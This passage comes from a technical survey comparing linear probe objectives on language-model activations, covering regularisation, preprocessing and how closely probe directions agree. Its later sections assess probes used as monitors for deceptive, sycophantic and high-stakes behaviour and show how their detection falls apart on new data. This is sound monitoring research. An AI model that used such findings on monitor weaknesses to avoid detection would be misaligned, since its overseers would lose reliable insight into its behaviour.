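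With this many dimensions, some directions give every training example in a class exactly the same score. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) calls this data piling and credits the observation to Ahn and Marron. Among all such directions, the maximal data piling direction puts the two piles farthest apart. Its formula resembles the Fisher formula:

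w = (total covariance)⁻ × (μ₊ − μ₋)

The superscript stands for a pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when the covariance matrix doesn't have one. Total covariance measures variation across both classes together. Carmichael and Marron note that the formula gives the ordinary Fisher direction when examples sufficiently outnumber dimensions.

Three of the four statements are enough to show data piling in two dimensions. If we leave out the false statement at (1, 2), we have true statements at (3, 1) and (5, 3) and a false one at (1, 0). Both true statements score 2 along the direction (1, −1), and the false one scores 1.

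| Direction | Scores of the true statements | Score of the false statement | Distance between the classes along it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (3, 2) | 11 and 21 | 3 | 2.22 |
| Maximum margin, (2, 1) | 7 and 13 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Data piling, (1, −1) | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.71 |

The last column divides the gap between the nearest scores by the length of the direction. The data piling direction gives all training statements in a class the same score, but the two classes' scores are close together, and a new true statement would probably not get the same score as the true training statements. This direction is 79 degrees from the difference of means. Carmichael and Marron warn that data piling directions can be sensitive to small-scale noise, though they cite cases with correlated noise where they do well.

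A maximum-margin probe always shows some piling, because its support vectors (the examples with nonzero weight) all lie on the margin. Its direction is the maximal data piling direction of the support vectors alone. If every training example becomes a support vector, the probe piles the whole dataset and matches a least-squares fit to the labels. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, prove that, for independent features, this requires the dimension to grow faster than linearly with the number of examples. Cao and colleagues' conditions also require the variance to be spread over many directions. Activations often violate this, because a few directions can hold most of their variance, so partial piling is a safer expectation than an exact match with least squares.

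Yao and colleagues measured a close match between hinge and logistic probes in real models, likely in part because both kinds of training end at the same maximum-margin solution.

### Why weak penalties favour quiet directions

Least squares shows the effect of the penalty in a single formula. Ridge regression fits the labels +1 and −1 by minimising the squared error plus λ times the squared length of w. Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out its solution along the principal components, which are the perpendicular axes along which the activations vary independently of one another in the linear sense. Because the coordinates on these axes are uncorrelated, the problem splits into one small problem per axis:

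weight on a component = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples, and both the covariance and the variance come from the whole training set.

Without a penalty, dividing by a tiny variance can turn a tiny covariance into a large weight. Suppose there are 100 examples and two components. The first has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 5 with the label, a correlation of 0.5. The second has a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.01, a correlation of 0.1 that could easily be chance with so few examples.

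| λ/n | Weight on the loud component | Weight on the quiet component | Ratio, loud to quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 to 20 |
| 1 | 0.0495 | 0.0099 | 5 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.000495 | 0.000001 | 495 to 1 |

With no penalty, the probe direction points almost entirely along a component that may be unrelated to the label. As λ grows, the denominators become nearly equal and the weights become proportional to the covariances, whose ratio is 500 to 1.

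That limit is the difference of means. For labels of +1 and −1, the covariance between a coordinate and the label is 2 × (share of positive examples) × (share of negative examples) × (difference of the class means on that coordinate). The shares are the same for every coordinate, so they affect only the length of the vector. Under strong regularisation, even a high-variance component therefore gets a weight of zero if its mean is the same in both classes.

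As the penalty λ approaches zero, the ridge regression direction approaches the Fisher direction if examples sufficiently outnumber dimensions, and the maximal data piling direction if they do not. For any positive λ, ridge regression gives exactly the direction of the Fisher formula with γ = λ/n added to each diagonal entry of the within-class covariance, where that covariance is an average over all n examples.

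Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues compared unpenalised and ridge probes that predicted people's birth years from 8,000 Llama-2-7B activations with 4,096 dimensions. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero. The unpenalised direction had a variance of 0.021, against 3.83 for a ridge direction with λ = 10,000. In a separate fit on 80% of the data, the unpenalised probe's squared error rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on the remaining data, while the ridge probe's rose from 0.27 to 0.28. The ridge direction also did much better in causal tests.

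Their formula applies to regression. Logistic probes have no such closed form, but they show related effects. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) compares logistic probe directions at C = 0.25, 1 and 4 and finds that they vary less between samples when the penalty is stronger. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the data, refitted their probes, and took the average absolute cosine between the resulting directions. The median across 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 when they tuned the penalty and 0.81 when they fixed it at the equivalent of C = 1. The difference of means was even more stable on average across layers.

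A probe's accuracy can stay nearly the same while its direction changes. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) varies C from 0.001 to 10 in a probe for hallucinations, finds that the AUROC changes by at most 0.8%, and concludes that the direction is robust, but the result shows only that the probe's ranking of examples is robust. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found training accuracy between 0.98 and 1.00 at every penalty they tried on a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large number of more specific features, to list the 30 features with the largest probe weights. The unpenalised probe shared 23 of its 30 features with the probe at C = 1, 18 at C = 0.1 and only 4 at C = 0.01. These counts may exaggerate the change, since a feature can leave the top 30 after a small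 drop in weight, but that alone can hardly explain an overlap of 4.

### Preprocessing as a hidden penalty

Converting a probe's weights back to the original coordinates does not undo the penalty applied during training. If a coordinate has standard deviation σ and original weight w, the penalty on its standardised weight is σ²w², so training penalises the same original weight more heavily on coordinates with a larger standard deviation.

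This changes the strong-penalty limit. On standardised activations, a logistic probe approaches the difference of the standardised means, which is (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ on each coordinate. Mapping the weights back divides by σ again, giving

w = (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ² on each coordinate

In the earlier example, the difference of means is (300, 3) and the standard deviations within each class are 100 and 1. Over the whole dataset, with equal classes, the standard deviations are about 180 and 1.8. The limit is (0.009, 0.92), which has the same direction as the Fisher direction and is 89 degrees from the difference of means. Strengthening the penalty here will therefore never recover the raw difference of means. Carmichael and Marron point out more generally that a strongly penalised hinge probe on transformed data matches a transformed mean difference, such as the one used by naive Bayes, a classifier that ignores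 correlations between features.

Projecting activations onto their top principal components is stricter than a ridge penalty, because it sets the weight on every discarded component to zero instead of only shrinking it. This removes low-variance noise, along with any class difference in the discarded components. In the (300, 3) example, keeping one component leaves a direction almost parallel to the first axis, although the second coordinate separates the classes just as well. Projection can also change which direction training approaches. If 500 examples are separable in 4,096 dimensions but overlap when projected onto 64, a weakly penalised logistic probe no longer approaches a maximum-margin direction.

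Even the overall scale of the activations affects the direction, because multiplying every activation by s has the same effect as multiplying C by s². Shi reports that storing the model's weights in 4-bit precision raised typical activation lengths at layer 10 of Qwen to about 430, compared with about 50 in 16-bit models. On raw activations, that increase would make the penalty about 74 times weaker for the same C. Shi standardised the activations before training, which removes the problem.

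Even after standardising, the default C = 1 is far too large to guarantee that a hinge probe matches the difference of means. With 4,096 standardised coordinates, the average squared distance between a positive and a negative example is at least 8,192. For 250 examples per class, C_small is then at most about one in a million.

A researcher may never see some of the software's default settings. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* applies a penalty by default, with C = 1, and runs its default solver for at most 100 iterations. That solver, lbfgs, is not plain gradient descent, so the theorem about gradient descent doesn't establish where an unpenalised fit will stop. The library's development version replaces C with alpha, so a value of 10 sets a strong penalty instead of a weak one.

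The squared hinge loss in scikit-learn's *LinearSVC* also changes how much each example counts. An example inside the margin has a weight of 2(1 − m), which can exceed 1. With an unpenalised intercept, the squared hinge direction approaches the ordinary difference of means as the penalty grows, even when the classes differ in size, whereas the plain hinge gives a cropped difference of means. *LinearSVC* also handles the intercept differently from scikit-learn's *SVC*.

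### What a paper has to report

Bajwa and Poesio train their logistic probe with λ = 10 on standardised activations, copying settings from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Readers can reproduce this setting only if they know the formula that λ appears in. With a penalty of (λ/2) w·w, λ = 10 means C = 0.1 if the loss is summed over examples, but C = 0.0002 if it is averaged over 500 examples. Gao and colleagues average the loss, so when they refit a probe on more data, they reduce λ in proportion to keep the same balance between loss and penalty.

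To reproduce a direction, another researcher needs the model and its numerical precision, the layer and token position, and the following settings:

- the exact loss, including whether a hinge loss is squared
- the penalty formula, its strength, and the measure used to choose it
- the number of examples in each class and any class weights
- every centring, scaling or projection step, with the data used to compute it
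- whether the probe has an intercept and whether the penalty applies to it
- the solver, starting point, stopping rule and software version
- whether the final vector is in the original coordinates, and whether the conversion came before or after scaling it to length one

The order in the last item matters because dividing by standard deviations changes a vector's length as well as its direction. Shi converts first and normalises afterwards, as do Gao and colleagues. Most of the list is unnecessary for a difference of means, but researchers still have to specify the examples and the coordinates.

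## How far apart are the directions in real language models?

Published cosine similarities between the difference-of-means direction and the direction of a logistic probe trained on the same activations range from below 0.1 to 0.99. Hinge and logistic probes give directions that are much closer to each other. Differences in the data and the fitting procedure probably explain most of the variation, but researchers have tested few of the possible explanations.

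### Rhetorical questions

Yao and colleagues compared all three objectives on rhetorical questions, which people ask to make a point rather than to get an answer. They used two datasets. RQ has 4,997 questions from Twitter, 2,332 of them rhetorical, each with an earlier tweet for context. SRAQ has 971 questions from Reddit, 609 of them rhetorical, each inside its paragraph. They trained the probes on 3,200 questions from RQ or 384 from SRAQ. The test sets had 1,000 questions from RQ and 484 from SRAQ.

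For each text, they saved the last token's activation at every layer of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Averaging over all tokens gave less stable results, especially on SRAQ. They then projected the activations onto their top 64 principal components, computed separately for each dataset and model, and fitted the probes to the projections.

| Measure | RQ | SRAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between hinge and logistic | close to 1 | close to 1 |
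| Cosine between difference of means and either trained probe | mostly below 0.7 | about 0.5 |
| Rank correlation between difference of means and either trained probe | 0.6 to 0.8 | about 0.6 in middle and late layers |
| AUROC of the trained probes | 0.85 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.85 |

The rank correlation is Spearman's, which is 1 if two probes put the test questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Hinge and logistic probes ranked the questions almost identically. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but varied more across layers and runs for gpt-oss-20b.

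RQ has 50 training questions per dimension, and even the best probes rank about one test pair in ten wrongly, so the training classes almost certainly overlap. The shared maximum-margin limit that would explain why hinge and logistic probes match on separable data therefore probably plays little part here.

A better explanation is that the hinge loss, like the logistic loss, tends to give the Fisher direction when the classes are roughly Gaussian with the same covariance. The scores within each class are then also Gaussian, so w affects the average loss only by changing the gap between the two average scores and the standard deviation within a class. For a given standard deviation, a wider gap lowers either loss, and the Fisher direction gives the widest gap.

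The difference of means had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the deeper layers. The trained probes did clearly better on RQ at most layers, but only slightly better on SRAQ, even though their directions were farther from the difference of means there.

The projection probably makes the directions look closer than they would be in the full space. The trained probes have no weight outside the 64 components, so restoring the rest of the difference of means could only lower its cosine with them. Yao and colleagues checked that the projection changes the AUROC of the difference of means by less than one percentage point. That check doesn't cover the trained probes, which could have put large weights on the discarded low-variance components if they had been trained in the full space.

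### Conflicting instructions

The cosines in *How Language Models Choose Sides* are far lower. Each prompt contains a system instruction and a user instruction that contradict each other, such as one asking for JSON and the other for plain prose. A program labels each example by which instruction the reply followed. The probes use 5,000 examples, half with each label, pooled across 41 kinds of conflict. The cosines and all the results for Llama use activations from the last token of the prompt.

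| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, difference of means and Fisher | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| Cosine, difference of means and logistic | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| Cosine, Fisher and logistic | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.367 |
| Accuracy, difference of means | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy, Fisher | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy, logistic | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy, surface features only | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

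The cosines are absolute values averaged over layers. The accuracies are each probe's best, and they are balanced, meaning that each is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The best Fisher accuracy came at the last token of the reply in Qwen2.5-7B and at the first in gpt-oss-20b, but the cosines come from a different position. In Llama, the difference of means did best at layer 14, Fisher at layer 26 and logistic at layer 20, and the table doesn't give the cosine at any of these layers. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so 0.022 is not far above chance.

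The three probes' accuracies differ by up to 21 points, although the paper describes them as "classification-equivalent". The difference-of-means probe does about as well as a classifier that sees only the kind of conflict, the wording style of each instruction, and which of the two opposing demands is in the system prompt, so it may have learned little about the outcome beyond what those features predict.

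### Honesty, compassion and reasoning

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found almost the opposite. For honesty, they wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake and a user asks about it. The model answered each one twice, once with a system prompt telling it to report truthfully and once with a prompt telling it to deflect. For compassion, the model gave compassionate and dismissive replies to 50 emotionally difficult messages. They averaged the activations over each reply and compared the difference of means with a logistic probe trained with C = 1.

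| Trait | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

These cosines are averages over all layers. For three of the four combinations, they are high enough that the choice between the two objectives has little effect on the direction.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found an intermediate cosine between the difference of means and a logistic probe, averaging 0.85 over the 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6B. The two methods used the last prompt token to distinguish 200 mathematical reasoning problems from 200 factual questions, matched for length. The cosine was about 0.99 at layer 1, fell to about 0.75 near layer 15, and rose to between 0.85 and 0.89 in the late layers. Both directions had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every layer.

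The two directions may agree partly because the classes come from different datasets. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.99, so both probes could be picking up mathematical vocabulary. Their agreement is weak evidence that either probe has found a direction for reasoning.

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers six properties in five models, gives indirect evidence of a large gap between difference-of-means directions and trained probes. The six differences of means mostly share one direction, which explains 68 to 97% of their variance. The paper attributes this shared direction to the mere fact that the prompt was modified. The trained probes for the same properties are nearly perpendicular to one another, with an average absolute cosine below 0.06. Six perpendicular unit vectors can have an average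 squared cosine of at most 1/6 with any single direction, so the probes cannot all lie close to the shared direction. However, each probe comes from the layer where it worked best, and if those layers differ between properties, some of the low cosines could reflect the change of layer.

### Does class overlap explain the spread?

Herbster and colleagues attribute the low cosine for honesty in Qwen to class overlap. Honest and dishonest replies are less well separated there, which they argue makes the logistic boundary rotate to classify the difficult cases. Their activation plots are consistent with this, but they did not vary the overlap while holding other factors fixed.

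The angle between the Fisher direction and the difference of means depends on how the difference of means lines up with the main axes of the noise. Changing the overlap between the classes does not alone change this angle. If the classes move apart along the line between their means and the covariance stays the same, both vectors become longer but keep their directions.

The other studies do not show a consistent relationship between overlap and cosine either. In Nabi's experiment, the cosine is lowest in the middle layers, where the classes are almost perfectly separated, and highest at layer 1, where they are separated slightly less well. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the Fisher probe separates the outcomes with an accuracy of 0.97 but is almost perpendicular to the difference of means.

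Separation on training data is also a poor measure of how much the classes overlap. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that unpenalised logistic regression perfectly separated the training examples for all 148 concepts tested, because there were far more dimensions than examples. Braun projected 1,000 activations per dataset onto directions fitted to those same activations. On the datasets where steering worked poorly, the classes overlapped along the difference of means but separated fully along the Fisher direction and almost fully along the logistic one. Such separation is expected with 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, however they are labelled.

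### Sample size and dimension

The number of examples can change the cosine even when the true directions are identical. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, so the Fisher direction and the difference of means coincide. With n examples in d dimensions, errors in the estimated covariance reduce the expected cosine to roughly

√(1 − d/n) when n is larger than d

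When there are fewer examples (n) than dimensions (d), the comparable trained direction is the shortest least-squares solution, which fits every label exactly. With balanced classes, its cosine with the difference of means is at least about √(1 − n/d), and the cosine is higher when the true difference between the classes is larger. The two directions agree least when n is close to d.

| Comparison | n | d | Cosine in the idealised case | Measured cosine |
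|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbster and colleagues, honesty in Llama | 100 | 8,192 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Nabi | 400 | 1,024 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Llama, Fisher | 5,000 | 4,096 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Yao and colleagues, SRAQ | 384 | 64 | 0.91 | about 0.5 |
| Yao and colleagues, RQ | 3,200 | 64 | 0.99 | mostly below 0.7 |

The idealised column is calculated for equal noise and does not come from the papers. Four of the five measured cosines are for logistic probes, some of them penalised. The calculation suggests that having very few examples in very many dimensions can by itself produce a cosine near 1. With 100 examples, noise vectors from different examples are almost perpendicular and about equally long, so the trained probe gives each example nearly the same weight. The high cosines for honesty and compassion are therefore weak evidence that the within-class covariance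 is simple.

Sampling error explains much less of the disagreement in the other studies. The measured cosines for rhetorical questions and instruction conflicts are well below the idealised ones, so the shape of the noise or a mixture of different tasks must also contribute.

Sampling noise also affects the objectives unequally. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* fits each method separately to two halves of the topics and compares the resulting directions. For last-token activations of English text in the E2B model, the average agreement over 20 splits was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for logistic weights. With token averaging, it was 0.724 and 0.182. The paper's caveats are that it used one fixed penalty and did not choose layers for the stability of the logistic probe. Still, this instability alone may give a logistic direction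 a low cosine with the difference of means.

### Penalties

None of these comparisons measures how the cosine between the directions from different objectives changes with the penalty, so the penalty's role is an inference from theory and from experiments on single probes.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* adds only a tiny constant to the variances when computing the Fisher direction. A larger constant would probably have raised the cosine between the Fisher direction and the difference of means. By the Kantorovich bound, that cosine can be as low as 0.022 only if the estimated noise has at least 8,000 times as much variance in its highest-variance direction as in its lowest. The logistic probe has an L2 penalty, which may be why it is slightly closer to the difference of means than the Fisher direction is in all three models.

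It would be useful to fit all the probes at several penalty strengths and report the cosine between their directions alongside held-out AUROC. If the cosine rose from 0.07 to 0.7 while the AUROC barely changed, most of the reported angle would come from an arbitrary choice of penalty strength.

### Several tasks under one label

Pooling different tasks can separate the directions even with unlimited data. Suppose that a dataset contains several kinds of conflict. Let pᵢ be the share of kind i among the positive examples and qᵢ its share among the negative ones. Let mᵢ be the midpoint between the two class means for that kind, and dᵢ the difference between them. Then

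difference of means = sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)mᵢ + sum of ½(pᵢ + qᵢ)dᵢ

The first sum reflects only which kinds are more common in each class. It is zero when every kind has the same share in both classes, but it can dominate when the shares differ. The second sum averages the directions that separate the outcomes within each kind.

For example, take two equally common kinds of conflict, one about JSON and one about verb tense. The first coordinate is 10 for JSON prompts and 0 for tense prompts. The second is 0.5 if the model will follow the system instruction and −0.5 if it will follow the user. Both coordinates have noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. JSON prompts make up 80% of the cases where the model follows the system and 20% of the cases where it follows the user.

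| Direction | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (6, 1) | 80% |
| Fisher | (0.37, 25) | 99% |

The cosine between the difference of means and the Fisher direction is 0.18. The difference of means mostly detects whether the prompt is about JSON, which predicts the outcome 80% of the time. The Fisher direction relies on the second coordinate because the first coordinate varies so much within each class.

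The results for real conflicts fit this account. The paper balances the outcomes overall, but this doesn't balance them within each kind. The difference of means is about as accurate as the surface-feature classifier in all three models. The paper also trained Fisher probes on one category of conflict and tested them on others. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average accuracy was 0.68 within a category and 0.50 across categories, which is no better than guessing. In gpt-oss-20b, the averages were 0.65 and 0.56.

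These transfer results support the idea that different conflicts have different outcome directions. They don't test whether pooling causes the low cosines between objectives. Testing that would require comparing the objectives within one kind of conflict, or giving every kind the same mix of outcomes.

Herbster and colleagues' honesty data already have this balance because each scenario appears once with an honest reply and once with a dishonest one, so the scenario's topic cancels in the difference of means. This matching and the small number of examples both make a high cosine more likely, and the published results aren't enough to separate their effects.

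### What disagreement means for the examples flagged

Two probes with different directions may still rank examples in nearly the same order. In the earlier (300, 3) example, the cosine between the Fisher direction and the difference of means is 0.02, but their scores across the whole dataset have a correlation of 0.92. The correlation depends on how much the activations vary along each coordinate, which the cosine ignores.

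Comparing rankings therefore tests more directly whether two probes would flag the same examples. Yao and colleagues took the 20% of test questions that each probe scored highest and the 20% it scored lowest. They measured the overlap between two probes' lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one.

The index between the difference of means and the trained probes was around 0.25 for the highest-scoring questions and typically around 0.5 for the lowest-scoring ones. On RQ, each list contains 200 of the 1,000 test questions, so two lists share 80 questions at an index of 0.25 and 133 at an index of 0.5. Two random lists would share about 40.

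A moderator who reviewed the 200 questions ranked most rhetorical would thus see 120 of them replaced after switching from the difference of means to a logistic probe. On SRAQ, the lists can differ this much even though the probes have similar AUROCs, because AUROC doesn't change when rhetorical questions trade places with each other in the ranking.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring lists differ more because rhetorical questions are more varied than informational ones. For SRAQ, class sizes could also contribute. If its test set has the same class balance as the full dataset, the lowest-scoring 20% under a probe that separates the classes perfectly would come from about 180 informational questions, and the highest-scoring 20% from about 304 rhetorical ones. If two such probes ordered the questions within each class at random, the expected Jaccard indices would be about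 0.37 for the lowest-scoring lists and 0.19 for the highest-scoring ones, even if both classes were equally varied. Class sizes can't explain the same pattern on RQ, where rhetorical questions are the smaller class.

For a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms, only the ranking of the highest-scoring prompts matters. Bajwa and Poesio tested probes for high-stakes situations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 high-stakes and 500 low-stakes prompts held out from the training dataset. They averaged each probe's scores over all the words in a prompt. The difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of 0.962 and the logistic probe 0.993. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of low-stakes prompts, the difference-of-means probe caught 40% of the high-stakes prompts and the logistic probe 86%. They chose the layer using the difference-of-means probe's AUROC, so this choice is unlikely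 to have favoured the logistic probe.

The two probes performed almost equally well at detecting sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim. With last-token activations, the difference of means had an AUROC of 0.976 and caught 86.2% of sycophantic replies, while the logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.975 and caught 85.9% at the same false-alarm rate. The probes may still flag different replies. Each misses about 14% of the sycophantic replies, so they could disagree on as many as 28% of them.

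## Which objective detects best on data it was not trained on?

Most test examples in the last section came from the same datasets as the training examples. A monitor will also have to handle new topics, new formats and harder problems, where the ranking of the objectives can change. In one comparison below, logistic regression beats the difference of means by 0.05 AUROC on held-out examples but loses to it by 0.14 on a new dataset.

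Early evidence favoured the difference of means. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose finetuned language models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. In the first version of the paper, they trained probes on addition problems and tested whether the probes still tracked the correct answer on harder problems in the "Bob" contexts. The difference of means generalised best of the methods they compared.

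That ranking came from a single dataset. The later version of the paper covers 12 datasets, and its best method is logistic regression on contrast pairs, which present the same question with opposite answers. This method recovers 89% of the AUROC gap between contexts where the model answers truthfully and contexts where it doesn't.

### Quiet and loud shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. How much it varies within each class largely determines whether it harms a fitted probe or the difference of means more.

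Suppose one coordinate carries the real concept, with a gap of 2 between the class means and a standard deviation of 1. A second, independent coordinate carries a shortcut. In new data, the shortcut keeps its spread, but its mean is the same in both classes.

| Shortcut | Direction | Weights (concept, shortcut) | AUROC on training distribution | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet: gap 0.2, standard deviation 0.05 | Difference of means | (2, 0.2) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
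| Quiet | Fisher | (2, 80) | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| Loud: gap 20, standard deviation 10 | Difference of means | (2, 20) | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Loud | Fisher | (2, 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The Fisher direction gives the quiet shortcut a very large weight because its gap is tiny but very consistent. The difference of means gives that shortcut almost no weight, but the loud shortcut dominates its direction. If the quiet shortcut reversed in the new data instead of vanishing, the Fisher direction's AUROC would fall to 0.03.

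A high-variance feature can also hurt the difference of means when its average is the same in both classes. This happened in the earlier example with diagonal noise, where the Fisher direction did better as long as the noise kept the same shape.

### What pairing removes

Researchers can remove many confounds by building the data in pairs before they train a probe. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", which share a subject and template and differ in one content word. If an activation is roughly a topic part plus a truth part, subtracting one sentence's activation from the other's cancels the topic part, so the difference of means contains none of it. In unpaired data with balanced topics, the topic parts cancel only on average, so some of the topic remains by chance in any finite sample.

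Subtraction can't remove a feature that differs in the same way within every pair. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, the same facts follow a system prompt that calls the assistant honest in one case and deceptive in the other. The difference could therefore include the model's representation of the word "deceptive" as well as any intention to deceive.

Pairing also cancels topic differences only when the direction is computed. A monitor later scores activations one at a time, and each still contains topic features. Unless the direction is perpendicular to those features, the topic still affects the score. Unlike a difference of means, a fitted probe can learn to compensate for this.

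### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio provide the most detailed comparison under a change of data, all on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes for three behaviours and tested each on data of a different kind:

- **Deception:** The training data are 306 true facts, cut off five words before the end, each under an honest and a deceptive system prompt. AI Liar has 54 test examples, in which the system prompt alone determines whether an identical answer is a lie. Roleplaying has 742, in which the honest and deceptive answers themselves differ.
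- **High stakes:** The training data are synthetic single prompts. The new test set, Anthropic-HH, has 2,984 real conversations with several turns.
- **Sycophancy:** The training data are replies to a professor's claims about cities, translations, companies and general facts. The new test set keeps this format but uses arithmetic.

The table gives AUROCs for probes that score only the last token and probes that average their scores over all relevant tokens.

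| Test set | Difference of means, last token | Logistic, last token | Difference of means, averaged | Logistic, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, held out | 0.948 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AI Liar | 0.959 | 0.818 | 0.992 | 0.974 |
| Roleplaying | 0.669 | 0.554 | 0.654 | 0.706 |
| High stakes, held out | 0.885 | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.993 |
| Anthropic-HH | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.737 | 0.774 |
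| Sycophancy, held out | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.970 |
| Arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.802 | 0.825 |

With last-token activations, logistic regression is clearly best on two of the three held-out sets but on none of the four new ones. Deception shows the largest reversal and has the fewest training examples, about 490 activations in 4,096 dimensions, compared with at least 2,000 for the other behaviours. We would expect this if the logistic probe had fitted low-variance features of the training facts.

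With averaged scores, logistic regression detects best on three of the four new sets, possibly because averaging reduces the effect of quirks in single tokens. The exception, AI Liar, is too small to show which objective is better, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two averaged probes overlap there. These intervals are clearly separate only on Anthropic-HH.

Bajwa and Poesio conclude that logistic regression is the best detector of deception on new data, with an AUROC of 0.722 on two test sets combined, Roleplaying and AI Liar. Roleplaying supplies 742 of the 796 examples, so the combined figure is little evidence of how well the probe detects deception on AI Liar.

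The last-token difference of means detects sycophancy best on arithmetic. Sycophantic and candid replies share a template and differ mainly in the final answer, so averaging over tokens dilutes the signal. In 29% of the candid replies, the assistant agrees with a user who is right. Bajwa and Poesio did not test whether their probes distinguish these replies from sycophantic ones, so some of the AUROC could come from detecting that the reply repeats the user's answer.

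With false alarms limited to 1%, all the probes detect poorly on the new data. The averaged logistic probe detects 86% of high-stakes inputs in held-out prompts but only 5% in Anthropic-HH, and the averaged difference of means falls from 40% to 2%. For sycophancy, the two last-token probes each detect about 86% of held-out cases, but on arithmetic the difference of means detects 20% and the logistic probe 5%. Their AUROCs on arithmetic differ by only 0.03, so comparing AUROCs would miss most of this gap.

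### Concepts, kinds of truth and medical questions

On a much larger set of concepts, the two objectives are nearly tied. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, on 144 examples each. The average AUROC was 0.942 for the difference of means and 0.940 for the logistic probe, which is not a significant difference.

| Model and layer | Difference of means | Logistic |
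|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.948 | 0.940 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.955 | 0.933 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.921 | 0.942 |

This is only partly a test on new data. The test set adds hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense, but its other examples come from the same process as the training examples. The training data are also confounded, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model being probed wrote the negatives, so either probe could partly be detecting which model wrote the text. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, which suggests that much of the task can be done without the model's activations.

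The difference of means has a clearer advantage when the concept is rare. Wu, Arora and colleagues added 3,600 negatives, so that about 1% of the examples were positive, and measured F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that are positive with the share of positives that are flagged. Averaged over the four layers in the table, F1 was about 0.75 for the difference of means and 0.69 for the logistic probe.

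Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared a difference of means, logistic regression and the Fisher direction on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained each probe on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, and tested it on the others. Of the configurations they tested, logistic regression at layer 33, trained on activations averaged over tokens, had the highest average AUROC.

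The selection procedure gave logistic regression a small advantage. Ying and colleagues first used a logistic probe to shortlist five layers, then compared the three objectives on those layers. The shortlist could have excluded a layer where only the difference of means worked well. After choosing the logistic probe, they also tuned its penalty strength.

The geometry of these data plausibly explains the result. True and false statements are mixed along the directions in which the activations vary most, so truth lies along directions with less variation. The data consist of claims and their negations, which helps keep topics out of the difference of means, but the large variation in other directions can still distort its scores. Even the logistic probes trained on the basic kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies.

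Difference-of-means and logistic probes also performed about equally on medical questions. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* trained both on 400 medical facts in textbook prose, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It then tested them on other facts, rewritten in the style of a patient, a clinical note or an informal message. The logistic probe's AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average when the style changed, with the largest drop on clinical notes. These notes use fragments and heavy abbreviation, so their activations may vary in ways that the textbook examples don't cover.

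Changing the source of the questions hurt detection more. The logistic probe's AUROC fell by 0.12 on medical questions from the MMLU benchmark and by 0.21 on questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Rewriting a sample of the Indian questions in the format of the training questions showed that the difference in format did not explain the drop.

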